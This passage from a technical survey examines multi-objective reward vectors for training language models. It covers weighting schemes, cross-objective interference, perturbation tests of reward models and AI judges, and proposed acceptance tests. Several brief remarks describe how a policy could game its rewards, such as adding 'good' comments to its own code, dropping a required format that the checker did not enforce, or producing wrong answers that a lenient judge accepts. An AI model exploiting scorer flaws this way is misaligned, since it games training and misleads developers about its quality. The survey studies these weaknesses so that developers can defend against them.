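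Accuracy kept rising under WAS-PO but reached only 0.81, compared with 0.86 under GDPO. The model lost little by dropping the format, because the answer checker accepted the last number in a response if it found no marked answer. By step 50 the actual correlation had fallen to about 0.41, below the threshold for a reversal. But WAS-PO used a slowly updated average of past correlations, which was probably still above the threshold.

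Some tool-calling rewards were at times just as redundant, but none of those runs collapsed. Among responses that earned the length reward, it varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, so lowering it would have brought little benefit. The damage from a reversed reward therefore depends on how easily the policy can forgo that reward, which a correlation matrix doesn't show.

### Weights that adapt during training

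Training with fixed reward weights can't reach every possible compromise. Suppose a model could be trained to score 1 on accuracy and 0 on brevity, 0 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, or 0.4 on both. With positive weights $a$ and $b$, the balanced option scores $0.4(a+b)$, but one of the others scores at least $0.5(a+b)$, so no pair of weights would select the balanced one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give this as a reason to change the weights during training. Their argument depends on how freely training can mix behaviours, because a model that alternated equally between the two extremes would average 0.5 on both and avoid the problem.

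Jiang and colleagues' DVAO adjusts the reward weights for each prompt according to the spread of the rewards. By the earlier algebra, it ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as GRPO does and changes only the size of the update. For two equally weighted rewards with the same spread, its advantages are 71% as large as GRPO's if the rewards are uncorrelated and 32% as large if their correlation is −0.8. The model therefore learns less from prompts on which the rewards conflict.

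It did well in their experiments, where GRPO used the same weighted sum:

| Model and task | Accuracy: GRPO | DVAO | Length or format compliance: GRPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 39.0% | 42.2% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 46.3% | 47.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tool calling | 51.0% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tool calling | 58.4% | 63.0% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

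Jiang and colleagues write that DVAO had the highest average accuracy on both tasks and at every model size. Their results contradict this for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored higher (52.6%) when they trained it with GRPO on accuracy alone. Only 63.5% of those responses met the length limit, though, so DVAO still balanced accuracy and length better. Since DVAO can't change which response wins, its gains are evidence that smaller updates on conflicting prompts help, not that the original weights were wrong.

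### Why a rewarded quality can get worse

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, asked whether a better weighting rule prevents some qualities from improving at the expense of others. They rewarded models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity in mathematics and tried nine existing algorithms, including dynamic reward weighting. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one algorithm failed to learn, and the other eight improved conciseness and clarity while accuracy fell from its peak. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the same procedure, only the ordinary weighted sum had this problem. Accuracy fell on every model they tested with 7 or 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-8B-Base.

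They explain the losses with a formula for one small training step. Let $s(y)$ be the combined score of response $y$ and $p(y)$ its current probability. With a penalty for moving too far, the best new probability is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of about $1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The average of any reward $r_m$ then changes by

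$$\Delta \bar{r}_m \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\,\big(s(y) - \bar{s}\big)\, r_m(y) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

A reward $r_m$ rises if its covariance with the combined score is positive and falls if it is negative. For a weighted sum, that covariance is $\sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$. Lu and Jiang prove that the result still holds for methods such as GRPO, which limit how far each update can go, as long as the limits remove only a small part of the update.

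A reward can therefore fall even with a positive weight. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 because most answers are wrong, conciseness and clarity have standard deviations of 0.5, and accuracy correlates at −0.3 with both. With equal weights, the covariance of accuracy with the total is 0.04 − 0.03 − 0.03 = −0.02, so accuracy falls. This may have happened early in Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, where correctness dropped while the model learned to keep its answers short.

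Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, monitors these covariances and raises a reward's weight when its covariance gets too low. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER and 0.358 with fixed weights. Accuracy still fell 0.101 from its peak with COVER, compared with 0.149 with fixed weights, so COVER reduced the interference but didn't remove it. On a programming benchmark, it reduced the drop from 0.141 to 0.090. Where all the rewards were already improving together, it did about as well as fixed weights.

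The formula applies only to the next training step. In Olaleye and colleagues' mathematics experiment, with a correlation of 0.98 between the standardised rewards, the whitened sum has a covariance of 0.87 with the format reward, so the format reward should have risen at first. But correct answers in the wrong format had much larger advantages than any other answers. They were rare at the start and multiplied until they made up most of the correct answers, which a covariance check before training would not have revealed.

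The formula also doesn't predict where training will end up or explain why two similar models behave so differently. Lu and Jiang suggest that training is more likely to stall at a solution that favours the easy rewards if the model initially assigns the best response a low probability, or if that response has a low combined score. A reward vector that works on one model may therefore need retesting on another.

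### Whether decorrelation helps

A reasonable argument for decorrelation is that if two rewards measure the same thing by accident, a sum gives it double weight that no one chose. Bai and colleagues' small-model results show that whitening can accompany better scores on several tasks.

The covariance formula gives a reason to expect less from whitening. When rewards correlate positively and have positive weights, each one adds to the covariance of the others with the total, so training on one helps the rest. Whitening removes some of this help. In the tool-calling and mathematics experiments, the overlap between rewards came mostly from conditions that the developers had deliberately written into them, and the conditional length reward shows that such overlap can be useful. Removing the overlap would do no harm if it came from a flaw in the scorers. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend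 WAS-PO as a way to improve accuracy on new prompts.

Whitening is most needed when learned scores, such as helpfulness and safety, overlap because the judge can't tell them apart. No experiment described here has tested it in that case. A fair test would use at least three such scores as rewards, keep the normalisation the same with and without whitening, repeat each run with several seeds, and measure quality on new prompts with a different judge.

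## What perturbation experiments show

A reward vector is reliable only if its scores remain stable when developers reword rubrics, replace judge models or move on to new prompts. Perturbation experiments test this by making such changes deliberately. Researchers have altered the prompt and response, the judge's scoring instructions, and the scoring model itself. An analyst can also vary the sample of responses or the reward weights used to compute a covariance matrix and check whether its components stay the same.

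### Rewording the prompt and response

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the response pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways. Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. The rest are specific to one subject, such as renaming variables in code. Added quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score, so Wu and colleagues mostly checked whether the reward model still preferred the better response after the same change to both.

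Tests of ten leading reward models from late 2024 under 28 changes to their inputs found large losses of accuracy across the board, in many cases to below the level of guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so that model had probably learned to treat the box as a sign of correctness. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

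A few of the changes are adversarial. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the incorrect one. This is a realistic test because a policy could easily learn to praise its own code in comments.

Raw rewards often changed a lot even when accuracy held up. A shift that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, but an uneven shift does. For example, if a rewording changes three responses' scores from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1.9 and 2, the ranking stays the same but the middle response's advantage rises from 0 to 0.65.

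To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 with a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ with rating $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the model's score and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, is the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy on the original and altered pairs.

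| RewardBench subset | Ordinary training: original | Altered | With penalty: original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from altering the pairs, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate on both the original and altered pairs, so its smaller drop isn't an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

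The penalty also helped mostly with changes that training hadn't included. The loss from paraphrasing barely moved on Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the average loss from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples reduced the overall loss less, to 12.9 points, so the penalty contributed something beyond the extra data.

Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. The responses picked by the model with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons against those picked by the ordinary model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so a different judge would have made this evidence stronger.

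### Where linear corrections fail

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five single-score reward models, four of them recent. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Length also affected every model, but in different directions. The older model favoured wordy solutions to mathematics problems, while several newer ones preferred concise wrong answers to wordy correct ones. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. An alternative is to remove a known bias after training.

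To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues average the model's internal features over texts that show the trait, such as hedging, and subtract the average over texts that don't. They scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from the features $h$ of every response:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

The corrections reduced the biases for length and hedging, and for three of the models they also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions. Applying all three corrections together lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by less than one point, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

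The method failed for sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model otherwise got right, the models preferred the wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but it also made them less likely to accept right ones or had other drawbacks. The models' rewards also correlated weakly with how typical a text was of particular language models, by about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for some. Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant to linear correction too.

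A correction that works for one reward model can harm another. One test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for high or low stated confidence and whether the model could pick the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

A reward vector adds a further complication. In a model with several linear heads, the correction changes the score from head $k$, whose weights are $w_k$, by

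$$r_k' - r_k = -(w_k^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

Each head therefore changes by a different amount. Removing a length direction could improve the correctness head but destroy much of what the verbosity head is supposed to measure. A developer can avoid this by correcting only the heads that shouldn't respond to length. Fein and colleagues' experiments don't cover this case.

### Rewording the rubric or replacing the judge

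In the essay study described earlier, Sunkavalli also ranked 11 AI judges by severity and repeated the ranking with a paraphrased rubric. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.89 for the Portuguese rubric, above Sunkavalli's minimum of 0.8, but 0.56 for the English one. Eleven judges form 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, the paraphrase reversed 3 pairs in Portuguese and 12 in English.

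These figures describe the order of the judges. A judge that lowered every essay's score by the same amount could move in that order while still ranking the essays the same way.

Sunkavalli also compared five older models with their successors on the same Portuguese essays, scored out of 1,000. The table also shows residual halo, the overlap between a judge's competency scores that overall essay quality doesn't explain.

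| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Residual halo before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

All five shifts in average score were larger than chance would explain. The provider may have changed the software running the models at the same time, so the shifts may not come from the models alone.

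A uniform shift does little harm in GRPO if the same version scores every response to a prompt. The shift matters when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as RDPO's rule that caps a reward when the rubric score falls below 0.5. It would also distort a chart of average reward over time. The new version's scores correlated with human scores about as well as the old version's (0.53 and 0.51), although the 133-point drop looks like a serious decline.

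For a reward vector, the changes in halo are more worrying. Halo nearly doubled with the new Nova model and fell by more than half with the new Llama model, so replacing a judge can change how its dimensions relate to each other. A developer who measured the correlation matrix with the old judge would need to remeasure it. Sunkavalli formally tested the effect of version changes on average scores and agreement with people, but not on halo, so these differences are only suggestive.

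Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared many more designs. They combined four rating scales, three levels of prompt detail and ten models into 120 judges for the sentiment of sentences and 120 for their toxicity. After all ratings were converted to a 1-to-7 scale, the judges' averages differed from human averages by a mean of only 0.11 points.

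Some individual choices had much larger effects. Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the effect of changing scales came from one that ran from −3 to 3, probably because judges read its zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the choice of model the dominant source of variation, which fits their sentiment results. For toxicity, however, changing the scale moved the average rating by 0.19 points, more than the 0.15 from changing the model.

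Judges also decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions matched the known answers. Their accuracy averaged 96.5%, but this may be an overestimate because most of the reference labels came from the judges' own consensus. More detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy but made the judges stricter. The share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. With about 21 errors per judge, that is a difference of only about six verdicts out of 600, but the type of error matters in training because a policy can learn to produce more of the wrong answers that a lenient judge accepts.

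### Why stability is not enough

A judge that gives every response a 3 is stable under any perturbation, but its scores can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. A constant score also makes Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty zero, and only the other term in their loss, which compares the score with the rating, rules it out. A stability test therefore needs a second test that makes changes the score should respond to.

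In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built both tests for judges that decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Invariance is the share of harmless edits, such as formatting changes, that leave the judge's verdict unchanged. Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change the verdict. Some meaningful edits widen a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthen the claim without widening it, for example by deleting "may".

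Three annotators checked whether each edit made the sentence claim more than the evidence supported. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of 288 meaningful edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones. They excluded every edit that only added length or elaboration, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the meaning had changed. Whether an edit is harmless depends on the reward dimension being scored, since extra length should change a verbosity score even if it doesn't affect correctness.

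The judges graded each sentence, and Chen and colleagues chose a threshold for each judge that kept invariance, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, at or above 0.90. Across seven judges, invariance averaged 0.945, but sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that changed the verdict, averaged only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of meaningful edits. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 98% of harmless edits but changed it on only 9% of meaningful ones, so it would have scored very well on a test of invariance alone.

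The thresholds may understate how useful these judges would be as reward models. A change in grade that doesn't cross the threshold counts as no response, but a reward based on the grade itself would still reflect it.

All seven judges responded more to wider scope than to greater strength, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. Deleting a hedge had the least effect, at 0.210. Fein and colleagues found that reward models prefer direct answers. Together, these findings suggest a risk that, during training, one score will reward a policy for dropping its hedges while a second score, meant to catch exaggeration, fails to penalize the change.

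### From single scores to vectors

Most of these experiments tested one score at a time. Fein and colleagues' reward models each output a single score, Chen and colleagues' judges graded a single quality, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated sentiment and toxicity separately. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts all five HelpSteer2 scores, but they tested only the weighted sum.

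The total reward can stay stable under perturbation even when the individual scores change. If a paraphrase raises the helpfulness score by 0.5 and lowers the correctness score by 0.5, an equally weighted total stays the same. A developer who monitored only the total would not notice the problem until someone changed the weights or used the correctness score alone.

The RM-Bench results for the jointly trained reward model come closer to a test of a reward vector, because they show how much a more elaborate style changes the score from each of its five heads. They don't show whether the correlations between heads change. Sunkavalli's halo figures are relevant to those correlations, but they cover only a change of judge. None of these studies tests whether a reward vector keeps its correlation matrix, participation ratio or first principal component after a rewording.

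### When principal components rotate

Principal components can change from one sample to another even if the scorer is perfectly stable. Suppose two uncorrelated scores have variances of 1.7 and 0.3, so the first component is the first score. If the scores happen to have a covariance of 0.1 in a new sample, the first component turns by about 4 degrees. If the variances are instead 1.025 and 0.975, the same covariance turns it by 38 degrees, and a covariance of −0.1 turns it 38 degrees the other way. When the variances are equal, even a tiny chance covariance determines the direction.

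The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about symmetric matrices, limits how far a component can turn. Let $E$ be the difference between the two covariance matrices, and let $\delta$ be the gap between the component's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue in the original matrix. In one common form, the angle $\theta$ between the old and new components satisfies

$$\sin\theta \leq \frac{2\,\lVert E\rVert}{\delta},$$

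where $\lVert E\rVert$ is the most that $E$ can stretch a vector of length 1. In both examples $\lVert E\rVert$ is 0.1. With a gap of 1.4, the sine is at most 0.143, so the component turns by at most about 8 degrees. With a gap of 0.05, the right-hand side is 4. A sine can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound allows any angle.

A perturbation of 0.1 is realistic. Estimating the correlation matrix of five unrelated scores from 1,000 independent responses typically produces about that much error by chance.

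The number of dimensions is usually more reliable than the components' directions, because no eigenvalue can move by more than $\lVert E\rVert$. In the earlier example of five dimensions that all correlate at 0.3, one eigenvalue is 2.2 and the other four are 0.7. The first eigenvalue is 1.5 above the rest, so a perturbation of size 0.1 turns the first component by less than 8 degrees. The other four components have equal eigenvalues and therefore no fixed directions, so an analyst should interpret only the first.

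Rotating the principal components doesn't always affect training. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have unit variance, and the first has a weight of 1. If a developer raises the second reward's weight from 0.95 to 1.05, the first principal component of the weighted covariance matrix rotates 90 degrees, from the first reward to the second. But the weighted totals before and after the change correlate at 0.999, so the ranking of responses hardly changes.

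### Errors in the whitening matrix

Whitening divides each component by the square root of its eigenvalue, so it depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalue. For two rewards with a correlation of 0.96, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.04 and whitening multiplies that component by 5. If the estimated correlation is 0.98 instead, the eigenvalue is 0.02 and the multiplier is 7.1. The same 0.02 error in a correlation near zero would change the multiplier by only about 1%.

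Olaleye and colleagues prove a general bound. For $K$ rewards with weights $w$ and an estimate from $N$ responses, the expected squared error in the whitened weights is at most

$$\frac{c\,K^2\,\lVert w\rVert^2}{4\,\lambda_0^3\,(N-1)},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a lower limit on the eigenvalues of both the true and the estimated matrix, and $c$ is a constant that describes how noisy the estimated correlations are. Halving the smallest eigenvalue makes the bound eight times as large. In their two-reward experiment, the smallest eigenvalue was 0.355 for the average correlation matrix and 0.131 when the estimated correlation was at its highest, which raises the bound about twentyfold.

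The bound is very loose. With three rewards and a single batch of 32 responses, it allows a squared error of about 52, while the squared change whitening makes to the weights is only 0.25. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out an error larger than the correction. Averaging over many batches helps, but only if the correlations stay the same across those batches. Whitening makes its largest changes, including the sign reversals described earlier, when rewards are near-duplicates, which is also when the estimate is least reliable.

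### Resampling prompts and measuring again

A bootstrap estimates how much a correlation matrix depends on the sample. The analyst randomly draws as many prompts as the original dataset has, with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one, and recalculates the matrix and its eigenvalues. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval for quantities such as the participation ratio. The signs and order of the components are partly arbitrary, so the analyst has to match them before comparing components between repetitions.

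Drawing single responses instead would make the results look too precise. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, and Olaleye and colleagues note that this can divide the effective sample size by as much as the number of responses per prompt. With 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the 3,200 rows may contain only as much information as 200 independent ones. The standard error of a correlation near zero would then be 0.07 instead of 0.02. Centring the scores within each prompt doesn't fully solve this, because the correlation can differ between prompts, as it should for helpfulness and safety on dangerous requests.

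Chen and colleagues similarly resampled whole sentences, keeping each sentence's edits together, because several edits started from the same sentence. Their interval for the difference between sensitivity to scope and sensitivity to strength ran from 0.052 to 0.189.

A bootstrap accounts only for sampling error. If a judge's scores change when someone paraphrases the rubric, resampling scores from one version of the rubric won't reveal that sensitivity. The bootstrap also can't be used to predict what will happen once the policy produces different responses.

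In Olaleye and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the correlation between the accuracy and format rewards changed quickly during training. Under their whitening method, it fell from about 0.98 to 0.41 within 50 steps and to 0.19 by the end. Under GDPO, with the same starting model and rewards, it rose from about 0.96 to 1. A correlation matrix computed before training would soon have been out of date for both policies, and even the whitening method's slow moving average lagged behind the changes.

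The developer therefore needs to score new responses at regular intervals during training and recalculate the matrix. Re-scoring a fixed set of old responses at the same time helps show whether the scorer or the policy has changed, because any change in those scores must come from the scorer. In Sunkavalli's simulations, re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

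## How to build acceptance tests for a reward vector

An acceptance test is a check that a reward vector must pass before a developer trains on it. It needs a measurement, something to compare it with, a pass mark set in advance, and an action to take on failure. Without a fixed pass mark and an action, a developer can see a correlation of 0.9, decide it is probably fine, and continue.

Most studies of reward vectors report measurements without setting a passing value. Bai and colleagues, for example, plotted their effective information efficiency throughout training but set no value that a vector must reach. Chen and colleagues fixed a minimum for invariance in advance and treated a judge's sensitivity score as uninterpretable if the judge fell below it. That is a complete acceptance test, but only for a single score. None of the studies described so far has one for a whole reward vector,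 and it is unclear whether any laboratory or standards body has published one.

The methods below have all been used in published work. Psychologists have compared scores across measuring methods since at least 1934, and the studies described earlier used shuffled data, matched pairs of responses, edits and bootstraps. Combining them into one battery is a proposal based on that work, as are most of the pass marks and actions.

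### Comparing dimensions across scoring methods

Psychologists faced the problem of overlapping scores long before reward models existed. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test can be invalid because it correlates too strongly with tests of other things. In one of their examples, three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, lower on average than their correlations with parts of a general mental ability test.

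Every score reflects both the quality it is meant to measure, which Campbell and Fiske call the trait, and the method of measuring it. In a 1934 study they reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but each trait's ratings correlated at 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The word test was unreliable, but that alone would still have allowed correlations of nearly 0.5. The children's ratings were therefore much more closely related to one another than to the traits they were supposed to measure.

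Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure several traits with several methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose an AI judge and a group of people score the same responses on three dimensions:

| | Judge: helpfulness | Judge: correctness | Judge: safety | People: helpfulness | People: correctness | People: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
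| Judge: helpfulness | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Judge: correctness | 0.85 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Judge: safety | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.90) | | | |
| People: helpfulness | **0.65** | 0.56 | 0.22 | (0.80) | | |
| People: correctness | 0.58 | **0.55** | 0.19 | 0.60 | (0.80) | |
| People: safety | 0.20 | 0.18 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold ones are correlations between two methods' scores for the same dimension. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

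- The bold correlations should be clearly above zero. All three are.
- Each should be higher than the correlations between different dimensions scored by different methods. Safety passes easily (0.60 against at most 0.22) and helpfulness passes narrowly. Correctness fails, because its 0.55 is lower than both 0.56 and 0.58.
- Each should also be higher than the correlations between different dimensions scored by the same method. Safety passes. Helpfulness and correctness fail, because the judge's scores for them correlate at 0.85.
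- The pattern of correlations between dimensions should be the same throughout the table. It is, since helpfulness and correctness are always the closest pair.

So the developer has good evidence that safety is a separate dimension, but no evidence that the correctness score measures anything the helpfulness score doesn't. Campbell and Fiske thought that most tests of individual differences would fail the comparison within a method, so this failure is common, but it still matters to anyone who wants to control correctness and helpfulness separately.

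*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the average correlation between dimensions should be similar across methods. Here it is 0.50 for the judge and 0.33 for the people, so the judge may be adding overlap. The paper also recommends correcting for measurement error and testing each criterion statistically, since raw correlations can differ just because one method is noisier.

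The methods should be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske describe agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different ones as validity. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes using perturbations such as paraphrases and translations as the methods when evaluating language models. Scoring with two wordings of a rubric would show whether a reward vector's scores depend on the wording, but not whether the judge has a bias that persists under both. A judge from another model family would be a better second method, and human raters or a program would be better still.

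### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Developers often have only one method but can ask several questions about each dimension. Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015), in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, introduced the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) for such data. In a simplified form from Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, it is

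$$\text{HTMT}_{ij} = \frac{\bar{r}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\bar{r}_i\,\bar{r}_j}},$$

where $\bar{r}_{ij}$ is the average correlation between a question about dimension $i$ and one about dimension $j$, and $\bar{r}_i$ and $\bar{r}_j$ are the average correlations among questions about the same dimension. If helpfulness questions correlate at 0.75 with one another, correctness questions at 0.70, and questions from the two sets at 0.60, the ratio is 0.83. This is just under the customary limit of 0.85.

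Rönkkö and Cho prove that the ratio is a version of the old correction for unreliability, so it is less closely related to Campbell and Fiske's matrix than its name suggests. It also assumes that every question reflects its dimension equally well. HTMT2 relaxes this assumption by using geometric means instead of ordinary averages.

AI judges can also be too consistent. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) studied language models that answered surveys in place of people. They warn that overly coherent answers make HTMT and similar statistics look better than human data would. If a judge forms one opinion about correctness and repeats it for three similar questions, HTMT's denominator rises and the ratio falls, even though the repeated answers add no information about correctness.

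Using two methods instead of several questions reduces this risk. In the table above, the average correlation between one method's helpfulness scores and the other's correctness scores is 0.57. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.55}$ gives 0.95, well above the limit. The same calculation for helpfulness and safety gives 0.34.

### A battery of six tests

No single statistic covers collapse, dominance and instability, so a developer needs several tests:

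| Test | Data | Statistic | Comparison | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensions | Several responses to each of many prompts, with scores centred by prompt | Participation ratio | The same scores after shuffling within each prompt | Scale, weights and the cause of any overlap |
| Share of the signal | The same responses, with scores as the training method will add them | Each dimension's share of the total's variance | Shares that the developer wrote down beforehand | Rare prompts where a minor dimension is vital |
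| Single-quality pairs | Pairs of responses that differ in one quality only | Average change in every score | The changes that the developer expects | Qualities that nobody thought to vary |
| Harmless and meaningful edits | Edits that people have sorted into the two kinds | How often each score stays the same or changes | A separate minimum for each kind | Edits unlike those in the set |
| Resampling | Repeated random draws of whole prompts | A 95% interval for each result above | The pass mark for that result | Errors that affect every sample |
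| Repetition during training | New responses from the current policy | The results above that need no new human labels | The results before training | Changes between checks |

**Effective dimensions.** Shuffling shows what participation ratio unrelated scores would have in a sample of the same size. In a large sample, almost any real vector will have a lower ratio, so the developer needs a separate threshold for acceptable overlap. The comparison is still useful because a number can look impressive without being better than chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the structure of models' and people's answers to a questionnaire about engagement at work. For 10 of 37 models, the similarity was no greater than shuffling the questions could produce. If a reward vector fails this test, the next step is to add a second scoring method and fill in the matrix.

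**Share of the signal.** With weights $w$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the share of dimension $k$ is

$$s_k = \frac{w_k\,(\Sigma w)_k}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

The shares add up to 1, and the covariance between two dimensions is split equally between them. A negative share means the dimension has a negative covariance with the total, so a small training step will tend to lower that dimension.

**Single-quality pairs.** An editor changes one quality of a response and leaves the rest alone, and the developer records how every score changes. Inserting a factual error should lower correctness and will usually lower helpfulness too, but it shouldn't affect safety or concision. If one response answers the question and the other makes an equally accurate statement about something else, their helpfulness scores should differ but their correctness scores shouldn't. The developer should write down these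 expectations before scoring the pairs.

The developer should check whether surface features predict the labels in the pairs. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only such features could reproduce 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. RewardBench's designers kept preferred responses no longer than rejected ones, which created a bias toward short responses, so that picking the shorter one was right for 59.7% of pairs. If word count alone picks the better response much more or less than half the time, the developer should rebalance the pairs.

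**Harmless and meaningful edits.** The developer should set separate minimum scores for each dimension on harmless edits, which should leave the judge's verdict unchanged, and on meaningful edits, which should change it. If the two results were averaged, a judge that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after every edit would both get 50%. The developer should also recalculate the correlation matrix after the harmless edits. A change in the matrix matters if it is larger than the change from scoring the unedited responses twice.

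Rönkkö and Cho suggest comparing the upper limit of a correlation's 95% interval with several cutoffs. They see no evidence of a problem if the limit is below 0.8, a marginal problem from 0.8 to 0.9, a moderate one from 0.9 to 1, and a severe one if it reaches 1. If we ignore the correction for unreliability, a correlation of 0.82 has an upper limit of 0.86 with 200 independent responses, which is marginal, and 0.91 with 30, which is moderate. This rule gives developers a reason to collect enough data, whereas a rule that failed a vector only when its correlation was significantly above a cutoff would be easier to pass with a small sample.

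**Repetition during training.** Correlations can change a lot within 50 steps, as they did in Olaleye and colleagues' mathematics experiment, so checks every few hundred steps would be too rare at the start. Bai and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each task type, which makes sense when different tasks use different rewards. They also measured a single response's share of a prompt's total absolute advantage. For example, if only one of eight responses passes a pass-or-fail check, its share is half. If a vector fails a test during training, the developer can return to the last saved model that passed and fix the reward before resuming.

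### A worked audit

Suppose a reward vector scores helpfulness, correctness, safety and concision, all with a weight of 1. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.95, and the other two dimensions are uncorrelated with everything. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1.95, 1, 1 and 0.05, so the participation ratio is

$$\frac{4^2}{1.95^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0.05^2} = 2.76.$$

This vector would meet a pass mark of 2.5. A more careful developer would notice that helpfulness and correctness are nearly duplicates, but would find nothing wrong with safety, which has its own component.

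Now suppose the standard deviations are 1 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 0.1 for safety and 0.5 for concision. The variance of the total is

$$1 + 1 + 2(0.95) + 0.01 + 0.25 = 4.16,$$

and safety supplies 0.01 of it, or 0.24%. If the developer had decided beforehand that safety should supply at least 10%, the vector would fail badly.

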